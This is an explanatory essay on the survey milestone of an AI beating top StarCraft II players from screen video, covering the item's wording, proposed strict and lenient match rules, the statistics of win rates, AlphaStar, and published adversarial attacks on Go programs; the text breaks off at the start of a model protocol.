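# Beating the best StarCraft II players half the time from screen video: the milestone, the test and the forecasts

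## The game and the wording of the milestone

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy game for personal computers, released by Blizzard Entertainment in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998). Two players each build an economy and an army on the same map and try to destroy each other, acting at the same time rather than in turns. People have played the two StarCraft games professionally for more than two decades, which makes the game attractive to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers because they can measure a program against professionals.

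In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI, working from a video of the screen, would be able to beat the best StarCraft II players at least half of the time. Grace and other colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. It is hard to say whether AI has since reached this milestone, in good part because the question is so short. Understanding what it requires takes a rough knowledge of how the game is played.

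### How a game goes

In the standard competitive game, two players face each other. Before the start, each picks one of three races: the Terrans, who are human; the Protoss, aliens with few but powerful units; or the Zerg, insect-like creatures that fight in swarms. Each race has its own units and buildings and requires its own strategies, so players think in terms of matchups, or which two races meet in a game. There are six matchups, including three in which both players use the same race, and a player can be excellent in one and only good in another.

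*StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which the AI company DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to researchers, describes four steps to victory. A player gathers two resources (minerals and a gas), constructs buildings that produce units, builds up an army, and destroys all of the opponent's buildings. In practice, the losing side usually concedes well before losing every building.

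Most of the strategy arises because resources spent on one of these steps are not available for another. A player who spends early minerals on workers and a second base is weaker at first but richer ten minutes later. Some buildings unlock better units, so players also have to choose a path through a technology tree, often before knowing what their opponent is doing. A bad choice may not become clear until the armies fight.

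A "fog of war" hides enemy units wherever a player has none of their own nearby, so players have to send a unit to see what the opponent is building. The screen limits the view further. Its main part shows a small area of the map in detail, in perspective, and players issue most orders there. A minimap in the corner gives a coarse plan of the entire map, and panels show the player's resources and the commands available to the selected units. Players therefore move the camera often. In 800,000 recorded games that Vinyals and colleagues took from Blizzard's online service, it was the most frequent action, at 43 percent of the total.

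All of this happens in real time. At the speed the paper calls "fast", the game advances 22.4 times a second whether or not the player does anything. Even a simple order takes several inputs. To send soldiers across the map, the player selects them, presses a key and clicks on a destination. Vinyals and colleagues report that humans make 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM), rising roughly with skill, and that professionals exceed 500 in bursts. Games last from a few minutes to an hour. A professional who keeps up 300 APM makes about 3,000 actions in ten minutes, and may have 200 units to control.

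Most people play against strangers on Blizzard's ladder, an online ranking. Every player has a matchmaking rating (MMR), which goes up with wins and down with losses, and the system uses it to find opponents of similar strength. The ladder sorts players into leagues, the top two being Master and, above it, Grandmaster. The ladder has many players, most of them not very good. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put the European region alone at 90,000 players in 2019, and less than one percent of the games in the sample of 800,000 came from Master-level play. Professionals also play on the ladder, partly on tournament maps, but tournaments determine which of them is best.

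### The survey item

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran their survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded. The questionnaire included 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw four of these, drawn at random, according to *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a page by AI Impacts, the research group where Grace and Salvatier worked. Only 24 people got the StarCraft task, and they thought AI was about as likely as not to achieve it within six years.

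The full text is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. The task is to "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", and after a comma comes the condition "given a video of the screen." A short description of the game follows, with four features:

- "Continuous time play": the clock runs while a player thinks, where a chess player can sit over a move.
- "Huge action space": with a mouse that can click anywhere, Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions at about 100 million at any moment, depending on the resolution of the screen.
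- "Partial observability of enemies": this is the fog of war.
- "Long term strategic play, e.g. preparing for and then hiding surprise attacks": a player may hide a building in a corner of the map for minutes before anything comes out of it.

These features describe the game, not tasks the agent must perform, so it could pass without hiding a surprise attack. But they do affect what counts as StarCraft II. An agent that won with the fog switched off, or in a version that paused while it computed, would have beaten people at a different game from the one described.

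As worded, the StarCraft milestone restricts what the agent receives while it plays, but not how it is trained or built. A team may train it on millions of recorded games, let it play itself for the equivalent of centuries, or write parts of it by hand. Some other tasks on the same list do have such limits. The Go task is to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played, and one of the Atari tasks excludes all game-specific knowledge.

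The original wording of that restriction is looser than people tend to remember, because respondents saw "given a video of the screen", without the word "only". Read literally, this would allow an agent that also gets a data feed from the game, though surely no one meant that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, shortens the item to "given only video of screen", which shows how the survey's own team understands it. There is little reason to think respondents read it differently.

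### What "feasible" means

The researchers asked when the tasks would be feasible, not when somebody would do them. They defined a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" in under a year, and asked respondents to assume that the lab chose to try. Some respondents gave the number of years until a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible, and the others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

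This definition makes the milestone easier to reach but harder to judge. If a lab held a proper match and its agent won half the games, that would settle the question. If no lab ever holds one, the milestone may have passed anyway, and anyone scoring it must estimate what a rich company could do in a year on a project it has not started. *Atari early*, a blog post on settling the survey's forecasts, makes this kind of estimate for the task of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games. It concludes that a well-resourced lab could probably build a system for every Atari 2600 game within a year, so the task was more likely than not already feasible, though nobody had done exactly what the survey described. The post describes the StarCraft milestone only as "close".

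The definition also allows a lab a generous year, which covers the whole effort, including training, and it limits cost only to what the best-resourced labs could pay. Needing forty engineers and a great many processors therefore wouldn't make the milestone infeasible, though it would be a serious objection if nobody knew how to do it.

### What was known in 2016, and the later surveys

DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than two months before the survey opened, and the questionnaire mentions both in a note to its Go task. StarCraft programs were much weaker. Blizzard's own computer opponent had ten difficulty levels, and the top three cheated by getting extra resources or seeing things a player should not see. It followed fixed rules, so people who found its habits could exploit them. Researchers had written better programs for the older StarCraft,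 but even in 2017 Vinyals and colleagues reported that amateurs could defeat the best of them. DeepMind (2019) wrote that the best results up to then had depended on hand-crafting major parts of the system and heavily restricting the rules. The people who answered in 2016 were therefore forecasting a rise from below amateur level to the level of the best players, with Go as a recent example of how quickly that can happen.

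The item stayed in the later surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reran the 2016 survey with almost all questions unchanged, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated it with 2,778 respondents and the same definition of feasible. The StarCraft text in the 2023 paper matches the 2016 questionnaire word for word. Grace and colleagues kept all 32 of the old tasks regardless of whether they would judge them achieved, so the item's presence in 2023 doesn't show that they thought AI had yet to reach the milestone.

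### The same challenge at DeepMind

The survey required the AI to play from video, and people who worked on the game also saw playing without it as a simplification. At the end of their 2017 paper, Vinyals and colleagues list the simplifications in the version of the game they were releasing. An agent received preprocessed data instead of the picture, and gave orders through ready-made commands instead of a keyboard and mouse. The game paused between steps, so the agent could compute for as long as it needed. In the full game, it could only play Blizzard's built-in opponent, whose easiest level was already too strong for the learning agents in the paper.

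They then describe what they consider the "real" challenge: agents that play the best humans "on their own turf, that is with RGB pixel observations and strict time limits." RGB pixels are the red, green and blue values of the dots that make up the picture, so this is the same input as the survey's video. The paper came out a year after the survey, and its authors may or may not have known the survey item. But Grace and colleagues had worked out their questions in interviews with machine-learning researchers, so both groups were probably writing down a standard that was common in the field.

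The two statements differ in minor ways. DeepMind's includes strict time limits, which the survey covers only by describing the game as continuous. Only the survey sets a pass mark, which is winning half of the games.

### What a verdict depends on

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* describes the tasks on its list as "relatively well specified", and they are, compared with a question about human-level AI. But *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a blog post that grades the survey's predictions, notes that its author revised the judgement on StarCraft after publication. The item leaves four things partly or wholly unspecified, and these can change whether the milestone counts as met.

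The difficulty of the milestone depends heavily on who the opponents are. In 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar could defeat 99.8 percent of human players, but Oriol Vinyals told reporters that probably 50 to 100 people in the world could still beat it, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019). The survey is about those remaining players.

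The input matters just as much. An agent may get the picture a human sees, a simplified map, or a list of units with their exact positions and health, and a win with one kind of input is weak evidence that it could win with another. This is the only one of the four on which the survey's wording is fairly clear.

There is a separate dispute about speed and controls, which the milestone's wording doesn't cover. A reader's comment under *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* describes how critics tend to move from one objection to the next. Once the number of actions per minute looks fair, a critic can object that the program clicks with perfect precision, and if it is then given a virtual mouse, that no human takes in the whole screen at once. The commenter thought the debate somewhat misguided, but anyone judging whether the milestone has been met still has to decide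 which limits on the program are enough.

The milestone requires an agent to win "at least 50% of the time", but a short series cannot distinguish an agent that wins half its games from one that wins 40 percent. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement rested largely on five straight wins over one professional, Grzegorz Komincz. The milestone's wording also doesn't specify whether the 50% applies to each of the best players, to each matchup, or to all the games pooled.

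## Setting the rules: opponents, input, controls and speed

The survey left most match rules open, so a judge has to supply them. Nearly every rule has a strict and a lenient version, and the choice between them could decide whether an agent passes. The judge should therefore choose the rules before seeing any results.

### Opponents

"The best human Starcraft 2 players" could mean the world's number one, the top ten or so, or anyone who plays for a living.

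The world number one is a poor yardstick because the title keeps changing hands. At the 2024 Esports World Cup, a tournament in Riyadh that served as the world championship, the French Terran player Clément "Clem" Desplanches won all eight of his games against the favourite, the Finnish Zerg player Joona "Serral" Sotala, according to Esports World Cup's *Clem Dominates in StarCraft II*. A year later, Clem went out early and Serral took the title, beating the Korean Protoss player Kim "Classic" Doh-woo 5-2 in the final, according to Esports World Cup's *Joona "Serral" Sotala Secures the StarCraft II* (2025). Clem beat Serral again, 3-0, on 1 February 2026, according to Liquipedia's player page *Clem*.

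The main Korean tournament is the Global StarCraft II League (GSL), held in Seoul. Classic won its second season of 2025, beating Lee "Rogue" Byung-ryul 4-3 (Virtus.pro, *Classic is the Global StarCraft II League Season 2 2025 champion!*). The Protoss player Kim "herO" Joon-ho won the first two seasons of 2026, beating Shin "SHIN" Hee-beom in May (스포츠월드, *SOOP ‘2026 GSL 시즌1’, 김준호 우승으로 마무리*) and Kim "Cure" Doh-wook in June (문, 2026, *SOOP, '2026 GSL 시즌2' 김준호 우승*). He also won a season of RSL, an international league, and Serral won the next one (문, 2026, *SOOP, '스타크래프트2' 글로벌 대회 2개 연속 한국어 독점 중계*).

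On these results, the best player in 2026 is either Serral or herO, with Clem close behind, and a firmer ranking would be hard to defend. A top ten would add Rogue, Classic, Cure, SHIN and Cho "Maru" Seong-ju, who reached the semi-finals of both GSL seasons, and probably Kang "Solar" Min-soo and Byun "ByuN" Hyun-woo, who both qualified for the final of a Chinese series of 30 weekly tournaments. Another judge might swap the last two or three names, but that would hardly change the milestone's difficulty.

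Beating an ordinary professional would be much easier. Liquipedia gives Clem's scores in the group stages of two European championships in late 2020 as 12-2 and 14-4. His opponents, who had all reached the region's top event, won six of the 32 games. That is a small sample from one player's record, but it suggests that a mid-level professional wins about one game in five against a player near the top. An agent at that level would therefore fall far short of winning half its games against the best players.

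A high ladder rank is even weaker evidence. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players, which put it in Grandmaster, but the remaining 0.2 percent includes about 180 people in Europe alone. Ladder opponents also play single games, usually without preparing for each other, while tournament opponents play a series of games and often know each other's habits.

The survey's Go task suggests reading "best" as something like the top ten. That task is also about the best players, and it mentions Lee Sedol, who was one of the strongest players in the world in 2016 but not ranked first. The lenient reading, which accepts any established professional, isn't absurd, since professionals are a tiny fraction of players and respondents may have had nothing more exact in mind. But it fits the superlative "best" less well. A strict judge should ask for several top-ten players, including at least one leading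 player of each race.

### Input

Both sets of rules should leave training unrestricted, because the wording doesn't limit it. A team could then, for instance, use labels taken from the game's data to teach an agent to recognise units. A strict judge could forbid this by extending the video condition from play to training, on the grounds that a person learns the game from the screen. But people also learn away from play, by reading tables of unit statistics and watching recordings that show both sides at once.

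During play, a judge has to decide what counts as the picture. Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, describes three ways in which DeepMind and Blizzard's research software can show the game to a program:

- The render interface gives a 3D picture "very similar to what the human players see".
- The feature interface gives feature layers, which are flat top-down maps of single properties, such as unit type.
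- The raw interface gives a list of units with everything the player is entitled to know about them.

Only the first of these is a video of the screen. Even a lenient judge should reject feature layers, because the software has already identified each unit and labelled it in the map, though the layers look like pictures and a sequence of them could arguably count as a video. The judge should also check that a program using the rendered picture doesn't receive numbers from the game as well.

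Some researchers would consider the video requirement too fussy. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between people and game-playing programs, acknowledges that playing from pixels is often proposed as a way to make these contests fairer. But it argues that recognising patterns of pixels isn't what we picture when we think of an expert at play, and that the form of the input shouldn't hold back research, particularly in games where people are still ahead. That is a reasonable view about what to study, but it has little bearing on this milestone because the survey's task definition requires video.

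The wording doesn't specify a resolution or frame rate. A strict version would require the picture a professional sees, at full size and a monitor's normal frame rate, while a lenient version would let the team choose. Judges should worry mainly about an agent that sees more than a player does, for example through an unusually wide window that shows more of the map at once. Shrinking the picture or skipping frames to save computation is of little concern, since the agent only sees less. The game advances 22.4 times a second, so faster video mostly adds smoother movement between game states. A sensible rule would set an upper limit at what tournament players see and no lower limit.

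Human players hear spoken warnings from the game, for example when an enemy attacks their units. A strict judge would exclude sound because a video "of the screen" most naturally means the picture alone, while a lenient one would allow it because the human opponent has it and many videos come with a soundtrack. An agent without sound would probably be at little disadvantage, because the minimap also flags attacks.

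Software that copies each frame directly should be acceptable under both sets of rules, because the copied frames contain nothing that isn't on the screen. A very literal judge might demand a camera pointed at a monitor instead. The camera would make the setup more like a person's, with glare, blur and a slight delay, but it would mostly test the optics.

### Controls

The survey also didn't specify how the agent sends its orders. On the strictest reading, it would move a mouse and press keys, real or simulated, and the game would treat this input like a person's. The advantage is that the agent can do nothing a person can't. This reading also preserves the "huge action space" in the survey's description.

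The lenient reading allows ready-made commands, such as moving the selected units to a point. Opanowicz explains that with the render and feature interfaces, a program can send only commands that a human player could also give. The raw interface is more powerful because a program can pick any group of units, anywhere on the map, and command them at once. A person would first have to find them with the camera and select them.

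Ready-made commands seem acceptable under lenient rules, since the task is to beat players, not to operate a mouse. Raw commands are harder to accept because a program would normally need the game's list of units to name one that is off the screen, and the video condition is meant to exclude that list.

### Whether the milestone implies a human speed limit

The speed limit matters more than any detail of the picture. When two groups of twenty soldiers shoot at each other, a person can pull back a few of the wounded before they die, but a program with no speed limit could pull back every wounded soldier at the right moment and send each one forward again once the enemy has changed target. It could then win the fight with an equal or smaller army, and might never need a good strategy.

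One argument against a speed limit is that the milestone's text doesn't set one, even though the survey restricts some of its other tasks. Speed is also a real advantage of computers, and nobody asked chess programs to calculate at a human pace before accepting that they had beaten the world champion. DeepMind capped AlphaStar's speed, so its results don't show how well an uncapped program would do. Someone who takes this view may suspect that an unrestricted AlphaStar could already have beaten everyone, and that turning the picture into the data it needed would be routine. Both are guesses, and nobody has tested them together in a match.

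The rest of the question gives some support to the view that it implies a limit on speed. The survey restricts the agent to what a human player sees, so it would be odd to let it click fifty times a second. The description also lists long-term strategic play and surprise attacks among the game's features. An agent that won every early skirmish by fast clicking would rarely have to deal with either, so its victory would be little evidence of the abilities that made the task interesting in 2016.

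The survey's wording, taken alone, better supports having no speed limit. An agent with superhuman speed that met the video condition and won half its games against the top ten could fairly be said to have reached the milestone, but many people who follow the game would feel cheated. Any verdict should therefore state the speed rule under which the agent played.

### Measuring and limiting speed

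Few good human figures are available for setting limits. Vinyals and colleagues put APM at up to about 300 in ordinary play and above 500 in professionals' bursts. For reaction time, the closest figure comes from another game. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that played professionals at a one-on-one fighting game. Its developers delayed the program's decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which they give as the average reaction time of professionals in that game, including the time to recognise an opponent's move and press a button. That delay equals about five steps of StarCraft II's game clock.

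Capping the agent's average APM at a professional's level works badly because the agent can save actions for bursts much faster than a professional's. A cap of 300 allows 3,000 actions in a ten-minute game. If the agent makes 200 a minute for nine minutes, it has 1,200 left for the minute in which the armies fight, or 20 a second, compared with about eight a second in a professional's burst of 500 APM.

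Average APM also overstates how much people get done, because it counts redundant actions. Players often click the same destination several times or switch between groups of units without giving them an order, partly from habit and partly to keep their hands moving. A program doesn't need to do this, so if it takes 300 actions, all of them can be useful. A program that sends coordinates also clicks exactly where it aims, while a person aiming at one small unit in a moving crowd sometimes hits the one next to it.

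Whoever sets a cap on actions per minute must also define what counts as an action. People spend 43 percent of their actions moving the camera. If an agent does the same, a cap of 300 actions a minute that includes camera moves leaves about 170 for everything else.

Capping actions within a short window limits bursts. With a five-second window, a cap of 500 APM allows an agent about 42 actions in any five seconds, however little it did beforehand. With a one-minute window, the agent could still use all 500 actions in the first few seconds of a fight. Even with a short window, an agent held to a professional's burst rate would still achieve more than the professional, because it clicks more precisely and wastes fewer clicks.

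Another option is to delay the agent's reactions. *Leveling the Playing Field* notes that OpenAI imposed a fixed reaction time in its work on games. It also mentions "sticky actions", a method from Atari research in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Sticky actions were meant to add randomness, but they also prevent inhumanly quick reactions.

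A delay doesn't limit the number of actions or their precision, so an agent can wait 230 milliseconds and then issue a stream of perfect clicks. The figure also favors the agent, because a fighting-game player watches one opponent and answers with a button, whereas a StarCraft player may have to notice a dot on the minimap, move the camera, work out what is attacking and select some units before giving an order. Even in the fighting game, results varied widely under a matched delay. Three versions of the program, trained to fight in different styles, won 11 of 12, 5 of 12 and 5 of 10 games against professionals.

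Simulated mouse travel is the most thorough remedy. The agent controls a cursor that has to cross the screen before it can click. For people, the time this takes follows a regularity known as Fitts's law:

time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

Here D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants measured from people using a mouse. Doubling the distance adds the same amount of time as halving the width. If the simulation also adds small random errors of aim, the agent loses most of its advantage in precision, and rapid clicks at opposite ends of the screen become impossible. Someone has to choose the constants, though, and the two sides would probably argue about them. Keyboard shortcuts would also need a separate cap, because otherwise they would still be instantaneous.

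Strict rules need more than one limit. A reasonable combination is a simulated mouse, a cap of 500 actions per minute over any five seconds and a delay of at least 230 milliseconds. Lenient rules can leave speed unlimited, provided the game runs in real time without waiting for the agent.

### Races, maps and preparation

The agent should need to master only one race. A judge who required all three would be asking more of it than people ask of each other. Wax reports in *GuMiho Wins HomeStory Cup 26* that when Clem played Protoss in that tournament's final, it was the first time anyone had played a major final with a race other than their main one. Even Clem is selective about when he switches races. Liquipedia lists 372 results for him as Protoss, 330 of them against Terran opponents, and his record as Zerg is nine wins and eleven losses.

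Even lenient rules should require the agent to play its race against all three races. Serral plays Zerg, herO plays Protoss and Clem plays Terran, so an agent limited to one matchup couldn't play most of the best players unless they gave up their main race. The survey doesn't mention races, so a lenient judge could still accept one matchup. Researchers often limit the matchups to save effort. Opanowicz mentions two projects based on AlphaStar that covered only games between two players of the same race, and his own agent played Protoss on a single map.

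The same reasoning applies to maps and the version of the game. Tournaments change their maps from time to time, and Blizzard has repeatedly adjusted the strength of units. Under strict rules, the match would use the current version and the current tournament maps. Lenient rules could fix one recent version and a few maps well in advance, so the team would not have to retrain the agent whenever something changes. But the human players might then have to return to a version they no longer practise, and would play below their best.

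People probably underrate preparation more than any other condition. In the GSL final of May 2026, herO lost the first two games to SHIN's early attacks and then won four in a row. According to 스포츠월드, he harassed SHIN with a flying unit in the third game and followed up with a well-timed attack. He changed his army again in later games. Against an unfamiliar program, a player may need several games to find a weakness. A short match without advance notice therefore favours the agent, as does one in which engineers can fix a weakness overnight.

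Under strict rules, the team would freeze the agent before the match and give the opponents its replays, ideally with some weeks to practise against it. The agent could still adapt during a series if it did so by itself, as a person does. Lenient rules would withhold the replays and let the team update the agent between sessions. This is partly reasonable, because a talented newcomer also arrives unstudied and improves between matches. But rivals soon study newcomers, and players who remain among the best keep winning after their rivals have learned their habits.

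### Two complete rule sets

| Decision | Strict rules | Lenient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Several of the current top ten, including a leading player of each race | Established professionals of each race |
| Training | Any data and any method | Any data and any method |
| Input during play | The rendered picture only, copied directly from the screen | The rendered picture, copied directly from the screen, plus game sound |
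| Resolution and frame rate | No more than a tournament player sees | The team's choice, if the picture shows no more of the map than a player sees |
| Controls | Simulated mouse and keyboard | Ready-made commands that a human player could also give |
| Speed | At most 500 APM over any five seconds, with human-like mouse travel and aiming errors | No limit, but the game runs in real time |
| Reaction delay | At least 230 milliseconds | None |
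| Races | One race for the agent, against all three | One race for the agent, against all three |
| Maps and version | Current tournament maps and current version | A few maps and one recent version, fixed in advance |
| Changes to the agent | None by the team once the match is agreed | Allowed between sessions |
| Human preparation | Replays and practice games some weeks ahead | None required |

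## Counting the games: how to show a 50% win rate

Whatever the match rules, a judge has to infer the agent's long-run win rate from how many of its games it wins. Matches between programs and professionals are usually too short to estimate that rate well.

### What a short match can show

Even a 5-0 win, the best possible result in five games, doesn't quite rule out that an agent is slightly weaker than its opponent. An agent that wins half its games has a 1/32 chance, or about 3 percent, of winning all five, so a sweep seems like strong evidence that the agent is better. But the exact two-sided 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 percent to 100 percent. This interval is the range of true win rates compatible with the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. Its lower end is 48 percent because an agent with that win rate would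 still win five straight games about once in 40 attempts, which is the method's cutoff.

Mixed results are much less informative. An agent that wins only 40 percent of its games still wins a best-of-five series about 32 percent of the time. By one commenter's count in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), AlphaStar won 18 of its 30 final ladder games with each of two races. That record is compatible with any true win rate from 41 to 77 percent. With 50 wins in 100 games, the range is still 40 to 60 percent.

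### How many games a test needs

A test has to guard against two errors. It could pass an agent that isn't good enough, or fail one that is. A common choice is to accept a 5 percent chance of the first error and a 20 percent chance of the second, which statisticians call a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power. The number of games is then approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

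Here p₀ is the win rate the test should rule out, p₁ is the agent's true win rate, and 1.645 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the two error rates. The gap between p₀ and p₁ matters most because it is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of games.

| Agent's true win rate | What the test should show | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Above 50% | Just under 25 |
| 60% | Above 50% | About 150 |
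| 55% | Above 50% | About 600 |
| 50% | Above 40% | About 150 |
| 50% | Above 45% | About 600 |

The last two rows matter because the milestone is a win rate of "at least 50%", so an agent exactly level with the best players meets it. Such an agent's true win rate is 50%, so no number of games can show that it is higher. The test therefore needs a margin, meaning that the games must show a win rate above a threshold somewhat below 50%. A margin of five percentage points seems tight enough for the overall result, since few people would care whether an agent wins 46% or 50% of its games.

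Six hundred games is a lot, but not impractical. At ten minutes each, they take 100 hours, or about 17 hours for each of six professionals. The agent can play all six at once. A company with the money to train the agent can also afford to pay the professionals for their time.

### Reading a win rate off a rating

A judge might hope to avoid such a match by comparing the agent's rating with those of the best players. Rating systems are built for this kind of prediction. The best known is the Elo system from chess, in which a player who is D points behind an opponent has an expected score of

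E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Chess counts a draw as half a point, but draws are rare in StarCraft II, so E is practically the chance of winning. A player 300 points behind should win about 15 percent of games, and one 200 points behind about 24 percent. The 400 in the formula is a convention. According to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Arpad Elo chose his scale so that a one-class gap gave the stronger player roughly a 75 percent chance.

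StarCraft II's ladder uses a different scale. Blizzard supplied the model for it to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, who give it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main paper on AlphaStar. When both players' ratings are well established, a player's chance of winning is Φ(gap/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and the gap is the player's MMR minus the opponent's. A player 300 points behind should win about 30 percent of games, twice as many as the Elo formula predicts. A player would have to be almost 600 points behind for the chance to fall to 15 percent. The model also allows for uncertainty about each rating, which pulls the prediction towards 50 percent.

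This model seems to work well for ordinary ladder play. Vinyals and colleagues used it to estimate the rating of the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch from his latest 200 games and got 6,334, while the ladder's average was 6,336. They also found that the results of players above 6,000 MMR followed the model closely.

But a rating based on few games is no more precise than the win rate behind it. Thirty games against evenly matched opponents determine an MMR only to within about 250 points either way, and a player rated 250 points below an opponent wins a third of their games instead of half.

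Aligulac, a website that rates professionals from their match results, uses a third scale. In 2013, according to its *Aligulac.com changelog and feedback thread*, Korean players started at 1,200 points instead of 1,000, and offline games counted one and a half times as much as online ones. Neither the Elo formula nor Blizzard's applies to these points, so a judge would need Aligulac's own formula. Writing for the site's team, Grovbolle (2013), in *[Aligulac July 24 list] Tasteless was right*, told readers that a gap of about 250 points or less had no statistical meaning. In *[Aligulac May 15 list] ForGGeddon averted for now*, the top eight players were within 96 points of one another. Years of tournament results had not separated them, so a few dozen games are unlikely to show where an agent stands among players this close.

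### What an average hides

An agent that wins 60 percent of its games against Terran players, 60 percent against Protoss and 30 percent against Zerg would pass a test that pooled equal numbers of games against each race, because its average is 50 percent. Yet any leading Zerg player would beat it comfortably. The average also depends on the mix of opponents, so doubling the number of Zerg players in the match would lower it to 45 percent.

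Requiring a result in each matchup is therefore better, but it takes more games. If a level agent has an 80 percent chance of passing in one matchup, it has only about a 51 percent chance of passing in all three. To raise the combined chance to 80 percent with a margin of ten points, each matchup needs about 240 games instead of 150.

A similar problem arises among individual opponents, because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A very early attack may beat a player who expands quickly but fail against a more cautious player, who in turn falls behind the one who expands. A rating can't represent this because it gives each player a single number. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time, all three end up with the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest in games that go 70-30.

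Vinyals and colleagues counted such circles among the almost 900 versions of AlphaStar's agents that they saved during training, requiring each agent to beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found about three million circles that included at least one "exploiter", an agent trained to find weaknesses in others, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. Strong all-round players may therefore be much easier to rank than specialists. But a professional who has studied one opponent for weeks is something of a specialist, so an agent's record against unprepared players may be a poor guide to its results against that professional.

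The formulas above are also less reliable when opponents learn during the test, because they assume that games are independent and that the win rate stays constant. Suppose an agent wins 70 percent of its first 50 games, then 30 percent of the next 50 because its opponents have found a weakness. Its overall win rate is 50 percent, even though it was losing most of its games by the end.

The AlphaStar team deliberately avoided this in its ladder tests by having the agent play under anonymous accounts. The team halted its intermediate test of 60 games per race because the anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. In the final test of 30 games per race, it used several accounts to make the agent harder to identify. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to opponents who played it repeatedly.

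### How people learned to beat superhuman Go programs

Go provides the best-documented case of a program that was far stronger than any human and still lost to people who had found its weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program couldn't read KataGo's internal weights, but it could query KataGo for its move in any position and use the answers to plan ahead.

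The first attacker made KataGo pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead at possible continuations. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it exploited a much deeper flaw by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

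This second attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, which the researchers judged much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker was bad at Go in general and lost to amateurs, even though amateurs lose to professionals and professionals lose to KataGo.

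A human could copy the attack, which matters more for a match against people. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would practically never lose.

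KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same version when that version used 4,096 steps of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

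- KataGo's developer continued the extra training, but a new attacker still won 56 percent of games against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 steps of search. Against a version from December 2023, a different attacker won 91 percent at 512 steps with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- The researchers alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A fresh attacker then won 81 percent of games at 512 steps, with less than 5 percent of the defender's training computation. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 steps, so the defence did help, but the last attacker of the nine rounds still won 42 percent at 65,536.
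- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. An attacker won 78 percent of games against the result at 65,536 steps.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, but that none of the three defences withstood newly trained attackers.

Exploits may cause less trouble in a StarCraft match. The attackers in Go were programs that could practise against a copy of KataGo without limit. Human players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. AlphaStar had also trained against exploiters, while KataGo had mostly played itself, and both groups of Go researchers say this kind of training may be more robust. But nobody has shown that it would be enough, and the Go expert's case suggests that an advantage can vanish quickly once a weakness appears in the game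 records.

That is a good reason to give the human players replays and practice games, as the strict rules do. But they shouldn't get a copy of the agent to train an attacking program against, because the milestone is about beating people, and a player preparing for a human rival has no such copy. The Go results also support the strict ban on repairs during the match. They suggest that engineers can easily block a known trick without fixing the underlying weakness, so if repairs were allowed, the players would have to keep finding new versions of the trick.

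### A model protocol

The following protocol fits the strict rules. Under the lenient rules, judges could require 71 wins in 150 games, with 50 games in each matchup. That would rule out an overall win rate of 40 percent or less, but it would show little about any single matchup.

- The team freezes the agent before the opponents start to practise and hands it to a neutral referee, who runs it in every game.
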